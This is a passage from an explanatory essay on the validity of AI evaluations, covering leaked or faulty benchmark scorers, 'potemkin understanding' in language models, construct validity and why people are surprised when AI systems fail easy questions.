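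In one experiment, researchers used a language made of letter pairs that are rare in English. A model might produce such pairs simply because it had just seen them in the prompt, so the researchers compared three requests. The first was for an ordinary English story. The second was also for an English story, but the prompt included the list of rare pairs. The third presented the list as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up 0% of all letter pairs after the first request, 0.2% after the second and 57% after the third. The increase came mostly from what the prompt said to do with the list, rather than from the list's presence.

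Other tasks asked the models to add a second, unrelated verb with an unusual ending, or to translate sentences under several new rules at once. In the hardest translation task, the right answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying could not help, but some models still matched the answer key exactly. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 telling phrases from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

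The models made many mistakes, and for Llama, which had only basic pre-training, some differences were too small to distinguish from chance. These results don't undermine the argument, because Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that models *can* follow the meaning of a new rule even when familiar text favors a different answer. A few clear cases are enough to establish that. They do not claim that the models understand language as people do.

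GPT-4o was tested both in this study and in the studies of altered puzzles. The same model can follow a new rule in one task and repeat an old solution in another, so neither "reasons" nor "recites" describes it in every task. Zimmerman and colleagues point out that plausible output does not reveal which process produced it. Their results make it more believable that a pass on another test came from following the instructions, but they can't establish this for any particular test.

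### Scorers that accept work not done

A scorer can also accept a wrong answer or give credit for a task the system never did. Rerunning or rewording the probe won't expose this if the same faulty scorer marks every attempt.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten agent benchmarks and found such faults in several widely used ones, including τ-bench, the benchmark with the shop and airline customers. Some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, and the agent should refuse and leave the records unchanged. The scorer checks the records at the end. An agent that returned empty responses also left the records unchanged, and passed 38% of the airline tasks.

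Suppose another agent passes 50 out of 100 such tasks. If an idle agent would also pass 38 of those 50, the other agent has passed only 12 of the 62 tasks that an idle agent would fail, or 19%. It may have refused the forbidden requests politely and for the right reasons, which would be good service, but the scorer can't distinguish that from silence.

The audit found a different weakness in SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. The scorer runs automatic tests on the repaired program, but some tasks have too few tests, so a repair that passes them but fails in other cases still counts as a success. In WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, the scorer accepted "45 + 8 minutes" for a journey that takes 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in tasks and scoring can make reported performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, an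 agent that completes 20% of its tasks could get a score of 40%.

Even a scorer that checks the final answer correctly may credit a model with reasoning it didn't do. o1 correctly answered that the 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour. It argued that the obstacle in the famous version of the puzzle no longer applies. The absence of that obstacle doesn't show that the change is possible, and o1 missed the obvious method of pairing each purple chameleon with a yellow one.

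The people who marked the unpuzzles for Malek and colleagues read the solutions as well as the final answers. GPT-4o got 19 of the 97 right, but 13 of those 19 solutions contained wrong or irrelevant material from the original puzzle. A program that compared only the final answers would have given all 19 full marks. That score would be accurate as a count of correct answers but would overstate how many GPT-4o had worked out.

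## Why exams made for people can mislead about AI

A test designed for people can mislead about an AI system even if it has no leaked answers, giveaway cues or scoring mistakes. A medical exam, for example, covers a tiny part of what a doctor needs to know. Examiners trust it because they have learned from long experience that people who pass usually know much of the rest. They have no comparable experience with language models, which now take many of the same exams.

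*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this trust carries over to models only if they misunderstand things in the same ways people do. The argument has five steps.

1. A concept covers far more cases than anyone could test. To find out whether a student knows what a haiku is, a teacher can't ask her about every possible poem.
2. An exam therefore contains a few questions, and the examiner infers the rest from the answers.
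3. With people this inference works, because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
4. A good examiner can therefore choose questions that anyone with one of the usual misunderstandings would get wrong.
5. If a language model can misunderstand the concept in some other way, it may answer all of these questions correctly and still lack the concept.

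The paper's name for this result is potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades built to look like real settlements.

### The argument in symbols

Let *X* be all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible haikus and possible definitions of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each piece of text *x* the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. The argument needs four more terms:

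- *f\** is the correct interpretation.
- *F_h* is the set of interpretations that people have, including their misunderstandings.
- *F_l* is the set of interpretations that language models can have.
- *S*, the keystone set, is a set of questions with none to spare, such that any person who gets them all right must have the correct interpretation.

In symbols, *S* is a keystone set if

f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*

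A model has potemkin understanding if it gives the right answer for every *x* in *S* but its *f* differs from *f\** for some *x* outside *S*.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others think any three-line poem will do. An examiner shows them a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables and asks whether it is a haiku. People with either misunderstanding answer yes, and only people who understand haikus correctly answer no, so this single question is a keystone set.

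Now suppose a model accepts every poem with the right syllable counts, but also accepts any three-line poem that mentions cherry blossom. It correctly rejects the poem about the bus, so it passes the exam. Later it accepts a cherry-blossom poem with lines of 6, 9 and 4 syllables. The examiner had no reason to check for this mistake, because no person in the example makes it.

Keystone questions are valid for models if *F_l* equals *F_h*, or even if every interpretation a model can have is one that some people also have. The logic is sound, but it doesn't show that real models have interpretations that no person has, so Mancoridis and colleagues looked for examples.

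### What the experiment found

The researchers used definitions as keystones, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They marked the definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

The models then had to use the concepts they had defined. They classified examples as true instances of a concept or not, generated new examples that met extra conditions, and edited examples so that they would or wouldn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to complete the third line of such a poem, it chose "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked separately, it seemed to recognize that the two words don't rhyme.

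Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the overall failure rates (which the paper calls potemkin rates) were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. A guesser would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to make guessing equal a rate of 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27.5% of the questions wrong. They made fewer mistakes in classifying than in the other two tasks, even though its potemkin rate is the highest. The table gives plain shares of wrong answers for all three tasks.

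| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

In the conference version of their paper, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classification rate as 0.44. This looks like an error, because the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.

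*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to the scaling and suggests that the doubling was meant to make the numbers bigger. There is a fair reason to double the rate, since 27.5% wrong is a poor result when guessing gives 50%. But anyone who reads the doubled figure of 0.55 as "wrong more than half the time" has misread it. The critique errs in the other direction by also halving the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had never doubled.

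Some of the failures may have little to do with whether a model understands the concept. In game theory, a model might have to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs, using no number twice, so that exactly four outcomes were Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. DeepSeek-R1 failed 63% of them, although it misclassified only about 9% of the game theory examples. A student who recognizes a Pareto-optimal outcome nine times in ten may also struggle to build such a table without trial and error. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern on psychological biases, misclassifying 41% of examples and failing 18% of the generation tasks. Those examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority view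 of three psychologists. These generation rates are also based on only 9 to 11 answers per model.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might have a strange but consistent idea of a concept, or no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write true and false examples of each concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked each model whether its own example was a true one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and the small reasoning model o3-mini only 1.5%. The overall figure was 11%. (The paper doubles these rates too.)

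Another test used questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong.

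In this test, the models' grades differed from what the researchers expected about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each mismatch means that either the answer or the grade is wrong, and the test misses cases where a model approves a wrong answer. Calling it a lower bound assumes that every mismatch comes from misunderstanding the concept. But the researchers also told the models to put a subtle error into some answers, and counted it against them if they then graded those answers as correct. That grade would be right if the change hadn't made the answer wrong. o3-mini almost never contradicted itself about its own examples but gave an unexpected grade 33% of the time here, so the two tests must measure somewhat different things.

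The contradictions are also a problem for the theory, which assumes that each model has one function *f* with a fixed answer for every piece of text. A model that changes its answer between conversations has no such function. The definition is very strict, because a single wrong answer makes *f* different from *f\**. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a long word has potemkin understanding of haikus. It makes more sense to ask how often a model goes wrong and whether its mistakes form a pattern.

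### Whether a definition is enough even for people

Mancoridis and colleagues write that GPT-4o's mixture of right and wrong answers about rhyme is "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". The LessWrong critique replies that students memorize definitions to pass exams without being able to use them. Research on mathematics teaching supports the critique.

Asghari's *Surprises from mathematics education research* reviews a 2004 study in which Barbara Edwards and Michael Ward interviewed eight students from a university algebra course. The students had to decide whether certain objects satisfied written definitions, which they could see throughout. Ward had expected few problems because the words were new to the students and had no everyday meaning. But the students replaced an unfamiliar way of multiplying sets with something they knew. Some used the school rule for multiplying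 out two brackets, and others merged the sets.

Researchers distinguish a concept definition, the words that define a concept, from a concept image, everything a person associates with it. The two often differ. *Different views*, a study of how students think about mathematical functions, cites many earlier studies in which the definition students gave for a function did not match the idea they used. In *The Role of Definitions in Example Classification* (2009), students classified number sequences before and after seeing definitions of "increasing" and "decreasing", and their spontaneous ideas could conflict with the definitions.

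Even experts don't stick to one interpretation. Asghari asks what fraction of a circle is shaded, and then at how many points a line crosses the circle. "Circle" means the whole disc in the first question and only its edge in the second. Mathematicians switch between these meanings without noticing, and no single function *f* would fit both of their answers.

So a definition is not a keystone for people, at least in mathematics. The haiku passage in the proceedings version of the paper sets a higher standard, that a person should define a haiku and give a few examples. But the algebra students' substitutions fell into two familiar kinds, which supports the claim that people's misunderstandings are regular. A teacher who knew about both kinds could write questions to catch them.

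Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a further analysis, they counted the keystone as passed only if a model defined a concept and also classified several examples correctly. They then checked whether it got ten more examples right. Adding examples to the keystone helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a hard standard, because a model or person that classifies 90% of examples correctly will get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

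The experiment has no human comparison group. Instead, the researchers rely on selected examples of mistakes that they think people who understood the concept wouldn't make. If students who can define a concept also misclassify a quarter of the examples, definitions are a poor test of both students and models. The results show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept, but they don't show that an exam full of applied problems, as most serious exams are, would be a worse test of models than of people.

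### Evidence from newer models

The seven models date from early 2025 or before. Studies from 2026 still find gaps between what models can state and what they can use, but the gaps vary widely by model and task.

The widest gaps come from small models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested whether three open models could work out what characters in short stories believe and then predict what they will do. In a story of this kind, a shopper might pick up a carton of milk without knowing that it has gone sour. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, so the model was following some wrong rule. It may have expected characters to act on what only the reader knows.

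When the prompt reminded the model of the character's mental state, its accuracy on behaviour rose to 63.2%. Much of the failure therefore came from not using information the model could supply itself, although 63.2% is still not far above guessing. Worked examples raised its accuracy on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy in judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. On another benchmark in the study, the gap between identifying mental states and using them was small, from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points across the three models.

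In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models competed in a simulated market where sellers choose their locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried one out only once in 135. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, did better. Under one way of organizing the task, it described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out in 25.9%, though each of these rates comes from only a few dozen cases.

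Stronger models also have this problem in harder tasks. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could work out the rules of invented physical worlds and then rewrite them in a usable form. The models passed 6 of 15 trials. Claude failed two of its five, both times because it lost or distorted a rule in the rewriting that it had first stated correctly, which is close to what Mancoridis and colleagues described. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five of its trials but failed three because its set of rules was bloated or badly connected. These faults of organization don't suggest that the model misunderstood the rules.

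An agent can also fail a task because it hasn't discovered the knowledge it needs to apply. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) tested agents on building working circuits in the game Minecraft, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 26.0% of attempts. All the models roughly doubled their success rates when the researchers hinted at what to investigate without giving the solution.

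The percentages from 2025 are a poor guide to what models can do with better tools and prompts. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, notes that models often fail when a tester only asks a question and succeed when the tester gives them tools or a suitable scaffold. METR found that for some agent tasks, such differences in setup matter much more than the model version. For instance, a model that could run code could check its payoff table before submitting it.

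In mathematics, strong models can clearly use the concepts they define. Lean's checker rejects any proof that misapplies a definition, so a system that writes a long valid proof has applied its definitions correctly thousands of times. This doesn't establish that the same system can tell whether a Reddit post is an example of naive cynicism.

### What an exam score still predicts

Even if the potemkin argument is right, exam scores can still predict how a model will do on similar questions. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an American high-school exam should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. This holds however the model reaches its answers, even if it accepts every poem about cherry blossom, because the same habits will help and hurt it equally on the second sample. The prediction assumes that leaked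 questions didn't inflate the first score.

An exam measures how well a model answers exam questions, but a hospital wants to know how it will handle patients' records, which differ from exam questions in length, wording and completeness. An exam helps predict how a person will do such work because people's abilities tend to go together. A graduate who can pick the right drug from four options can nearly always read a handwritten note too. A model that can do the first may not be able to do the second, so someone has to check both.

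*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) gives some evidence that the questions people find hard are not always harder for models. In GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. The models tested at the time did about equally well on both. Fodor takes this as a sign that models answer the questions in a different way from people, and wonders whether they rely on superficial rules. The first conclusion is more secure than the second, because a system can do equally well on easy and hard questions without relying on superficial rules, as a calculator does with short and long sums.

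Fodor raised a similar doubt about FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very hard mathematics problems. It checks only the final number, so a model might reach it by clever guessing even if a person would need deep insight. That was a reasonable worry about the benchmark, but models have since solved open problems with full proofs, so guessing is unlikely to explain their mathematical success in general.

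### Checking that a test measures what it should

Bean and colleagues list several ways psychologists check a test's construct validity. In a pharmacology test, for example, the questions should cover all the important parts of the subject, such as doses, side effects and interactions (content validity). Scores should predict later performance, perhaps at spotting dangerous prescriptions (predictive validity). They should also agree with scores on other pharmacology tests (convergent validity) and agree less well with scores on tests of something else, such as reading speed (discriminant validity).

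When an exam is made for people, the evidence that its scores predict performance elsewhere comes from people. A medical school may know that its students' scores predict their work on the wards, but researchers need separate evidence for an AI model's score, even on the same questions. They can also use statistical models to estimate which abilities explain a set of scores.

To see how benchmark makers handle such matters, Bean and 28 other expert reviewers read papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A search returned 2,189 papers. After screening by GPT-4o mini and then by the reviewers, 445 remained.

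Of these papers, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned a concept whose meaning researchers dispute, such as harmlessness. Most of the papers (61.2%) described an ability that combines several others. An agent's ability to act for a user, for instance, includes working out what the user wants and producing output in the right format. A single score for a combined ability can hide which part failed.

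Many benchmark makers chose questions because they were easy to get. This convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% of the papers and part of the method in another 27.0%, while 17.1% drew at least some questions at random from a defined range. Human exams and other existing sources supplied questions for 38.2% of the benchmarks. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query for a user's request, and only 32.4% compared models with people.

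The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, some of them influential. Its categories also involve judgment, and two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the review's percentages therefore mean little, but its main finding, that almost every paper had at least one weakness, doesn't depend on them.

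Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should:

1. define what they want to measure, and measure its parts separately
2. keep other skills from affecting the score
3. choose questions that represent the whole range of the task
4. explain the limits of any questions they reuse
5. check for leaked questions and hold some back
6. report uncertainty and use statistical tests
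7. study the mistakes that models make
8. justify the claim that the test measures what it should.

The second recommendation would have helped with the payoff tables. If the researchers had first tested whether each model could fill a table to meet arithmetic conditions unrelated to game theory, they could have told how many of the failures came from trouble with the concept. Bean and colleagues suggest something similar for GSM8K, whose word problems require reading, logic and arithmetic. A model could give its answer as an expression, such as 23 × 17 + 4, and the scoring program could work out the total, so that a slip in multiplication wouldn't count as a failure of reasoning.

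## Why a failure after a success surprises people

The examiner was astonished when the system that had correctly picked fluconazole got her next question wrong. How surprised a person should be depends on how likely she thought the event was. If she gave it a probability *p*, her surprise in bits is

surprise = −log₂(p)

A coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, an event with a one-in-eight chance carries 3 bits, and an event the observer was certain of carries none. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) calls this measure Shannon surprise and calculates the event's probability from the observer's current beliefs. Two people who watch the same failure can therefore be surprised by different amounts.

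As before, suppose that an able system passes 90% of questions of this kind, a guesser passes 25%, and the examiner initially considers the two equally likely. Before any test, she should give a failure a probability of 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 42.5%, which corresponds to 1.2 bits of surprise. The table shows the same calculation using the beliefs she should hold after different reports about the first question.

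| What she knows | Belief that the system is able | Chance she gives to a failure on the next item | Surprise if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 50% | 42.5% | 1.2 bits |
| One reported pass | 78% | 24% | 2.1 bits |
| The pass was the best of five tries | 57% | 38% | 1.4 bits |
| All five tries passed | 99.8% | 10% | 3.3 bits |

A pass raises the examiner's belief that the system has a general ability. If the system was only guessing, she then underestimates the chance that it will fail the next question. A guesser fails 75% of the time, so someone who knew that the system was guessing would feel only 0.42 bits of surprise at a failure. The examiner feels 2.05 bits, and the extra 1.6 bits measure how far her expectation was from the truth.

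Her surprise doesn't mean she was careless. A belief of 78% is correct for someone who has seen one pass and knows nothing else. But if her colleague ran the question five times and showed her only the best result, some of her surprise was avoidable. Her surprise would have been only 1.4 bits if she had known how he chose that result.

A single surprising failure doesn't prove that her expectations were wrong either. If a failure has a 24% chance, she will see one about a quarter of the time. An error in her expectations would show up in her average surprise across many systems that have each passed once. By her own figures, the next question should surprise her by 0.80 bits on average, counting 0.4 bits for each pass. If all the systems are guessers, the average will be 1.64 bits, about twice what she expected.

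### Surprise and the suspicion that the system changed

When a system that worked yesterday fails today, its users may suspect that the company has changed it. Companies do update their models, but a surprising failure is often weak evidence that they have.

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compared 18 mathematical definitions of surprise and found that they measure four different things. Prediction surprise is the mismatch between what someone expected and what happened, which the bits above measure. Change-point surprise is based on how probable it is that the world has changed. Information-gain surprise is how much an observation changes someone's beliefs, and a fourth kind takes into account how confident the person was. An event can be high in one kind of surprise and low in another. For example, the winning number in a lottery with a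 million tickets carries about 20 bits of prediction surprise, but nobody learns anything from it about how lotteries work.

Suppose the examiner thought there was a 1% chance that the company had replaced the system between her two questions with another one she knew nothing about. A new system would fail with a probability of 42.5%, and the old one with a probability of 24%. After the failure, Bayes' rule gives

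P(replaced | failure) = (0.01 × 0.425) / (0.01 × 0.425 + 0.99 × 0.241) ≈ 1.7%

A tester who sees a system fail after a success should be fairly surprised, but still almost certain that she is dealing with the same system. She would have more reason to doubt that if the system had answered the identical question correctly a thousand times and then failed ten times in a row.

### How people generalize from one answer

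The examiner in these calculations reasons perfectly. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how real people use a model's answer to one question to predict how it will do on another. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't revise it at all. For example, someone who sees a model correctly answer a question about a television comedy doesn't expect it to be better at arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained the language model BERT to find pairs that were likely to make people revise their estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 judgments over 79 tasks.

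BERT could predict fairly well which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates, so people's generalizations follow a pattern. Wrong answers seem to influence people more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Vafa and colleagues use an example to explain how a better model can give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who tries out the first model correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, and uses it only for that. A user who tries out the second wrongly concludes that it can do mathematics in general, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she gives it equal numbers of each, a third of the answers she gets will be wrong, while the user of the weaker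 model will get no wrong answers.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers compared BERT's predictions of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. If *b* is the predicted belief that a model will get a question right, the model's score rises by *b* when it is right and by α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where the weight α reflects the stakes. With α = 1, mistakes count the same as right answers, which suits a person who uses a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. With α = 99, the score suits someone who wants to be 99% sure the model is right before using it.

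When the stakes were lowest, GPT-4 matched expectations best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1, and the small model Alpaca 7B did worst, with 0.466. When the stakes were highest, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

The second result is weaker than the first. When mistakes count 99 times as much as right answers, the score depends almost entirely on people's expectations for questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 means that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of answering those questions correctly, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. People were overconfident about all eight models on the questions they got wrong, and a gap of one percentage point, from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, probably isn't strong evidence about GPT-4 in particular. All eight models are now outdated,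 and people's expectations have probably changed too.

In one case, people who saw Meta's Llama 2 70B correctly work out where a football player would end up after a series of swaps became more confident that it could do the same for another player, but it couldn't. The model also answered an economics question that required a calculation, then got a sum with single-digit numbers wrong.

### Judging AI by what people find difficult

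A teacher learns most about a pupil's ability from a failure on an easy question or a pass on a hard one. Suppose a strong pupil passes 98% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, while a weak pupil passes 80% and 5%. The weak pupil is ten times as likely to fail an easy question (20% against 2%), but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one. The strong pupil is ten times as likely to pass a hard question, but only about 1.2 times as likely to pass an easy one.

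In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people judge AI by their sense of what is difficult for a person, which the paper calls human projection. This misleads people when different things are difficult for an AI system.

The first experiment measured how many adults got each of 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests wrong. The 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, then answered the same problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of the easiest problems and about a fifth of the hardest.

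The researchers asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. On average, the first group expected ChatGPT to get 80% right, which was nearly correct. But they expected it to get about 90% right on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, whereas the second group expected a person to get 85% and 30%. Participants therefore relied on human difficulty when predicting ChatGPT's performance too, but about half as much as when predicting a person's.

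ChatGPT was about equally likely to fail on the easiest and hardest problems, but its failures on the easiest ones were more surprising. Someone who gives it a 90% chance of solving an easy problem feels 3.3 bits of surprise when it fails, compared with 1.5 bits for someone who gives it a 65% chance on a hard one. A person who knew that it failed a fifth of the time at every difficulty would feel 2.3 bits in both cases. 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, for which the formula gives infinite surprise when it fails.

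As the pupil example suggests, the participants' confidence in ChatGPT also rose more after it solved a single hard problem than after it solved an easy one, and fell more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. These distinctions were mistaken because ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to how hard people found the problems.

A second experiment tested whether people would correct the mistake if they saw enough results. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and after each one they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and half were hard for people, who got 23% right. The AI got 66% right in both halves. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI, for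 an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI solved them all.

The researchers presented the AI to one group as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and to the other group as a black box. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Only 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black-box group. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the difference by projection: someone who thinks of the AI as a kind of person, and sees it beat people at hard problems, will assume it must also beat them at easy ones.

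These groups had only 59 and 58 members. In an earlier, larger sample, people shown the black box also over-adopted less, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. The researchers think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so the researchers labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" in the later one. The black-box presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, which explains part of the effect but apparently not all of it.

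### Errors on easy questions

ChatGPT's results on the school problems were an extreme case, because how hard people find a question usually helps predict whether a model will fail on it. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from three families on sums, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting a timetable. In nearly every case, the harder people expected a question to be, the less often the models got it right.

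The models still made mistakes on questions that people find very easy. Newer models improved mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, so they could solve very hard questions and still fail simple ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level of any task. GPT-4 was an exception on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues describe how early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition and nobody was disappointed. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people began to rely on them. Such a model might then fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but answer "3913 + 92 =" correctly. That failure is far more surprising than the early models' failures, although the later model is much better at addition.

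Older models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't handle, which at least warned the user. Newer models usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead. People asked to check the models' output often accepted wrong answers as right. There were only a few levels of difficulty at which the models seldom erred and people caught most of the errors, mainly on easy sums and many of the anagrams.

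The study left out models that reason at length or use tools, so its error rates don't apply to the leading systems of late 2026. The partial link between human and machine difficulty also appears in newer work. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* compared the two on more than 3,200 questions from each of two exams and found correlations of 0.32 and 0.33, where 1 would mean that models and students found the same questions hard and 0 would mean no relationship. People who expect an AI to do better on exam questions that students find easy will therefore be right on the whole, but correlations this low mean there will be many exceptions.

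### Expecting one ability to come with another

The examiner who generalizes from one question to the whole of pharmacology assumes that abilities are correlated. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that people assume this more strongly about AI than about other people. They had 203 participants answer 16 sets of trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

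Participants who saw no scores expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Participants who did see the scores expected an AI's results in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's, but the AI partners were about as uneven as the human ones. Even after 16 sets, participants hadn't fully learned their partner's strengths and weaknesses.

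The AI partners were uneven because the researchers picked a model separately for each subject to match the human partners. Since the "AI" combined different models, the experiment can't show that people are wrong to expect a single real system to have related abilities. It does show that people were slow to give up that expectation when the scores contradicted it. The participants were also ordinary online workers in January 2023, when few people had much experience with language models.

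In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested the same tendency with one simulated assistant that did three jobs. They fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar mistakes, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten items of each job, in varying order, and learned the right answer to each item. For every 10 points more confidence participants had in the assistant at the end of one job, they started the next with 3 to 4 points more.

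Biswas and colleagues treat any such carry-over as irrational because the jobs were unrelated. That is too strict, since people who meet the same assistant in a new job have some reason to expect a good one to do well again. That expectation misled participants in this experiment because the three accuracies were unrelated.

Within a job, people changed their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. After one pass, the ideal examiner raises her expectation of another from 57.5% to 76%, so a failure carries 2.1 bits of surprise. If she went only half as far, to 67%, it would carry 1.6 bits. The confidence that makes a failure so surprising may therefore come less from overreacting to one success than from what people already believe, such as that an AI will do well at anything easy, or that an AI good at one job will be good at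 the next.

More experience with AI may not correct these beliefs. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose for a user in economic decisions, such as how much risk to take. Their average predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose, and participants who had used AI more were no more accurate. The study concerns choices rather than abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about how people predict failures.

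### Whether people stop relying on AI after easy mistakes

If failures on easy tasks are more surprising, they might also put people off more. Dreyfuss and Raux found such an effect with Dewey, a chatbot for parents. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey gave useless answers. Some saw mistakes that a person might make, and others saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is unhelpful but closer to the question than advice about baby food. The stranger mistakes lowered people's confidence in Dewey 80% more than the others did. Afterwards, 39% of those who saw the stranger mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group.

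A later experiment had a different result. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

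Bids fell as people saw more errors, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The kind of error made little difference, although Anthis and colleagues had predicted a clear effect. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents, and those who saw them on hard diagrams bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

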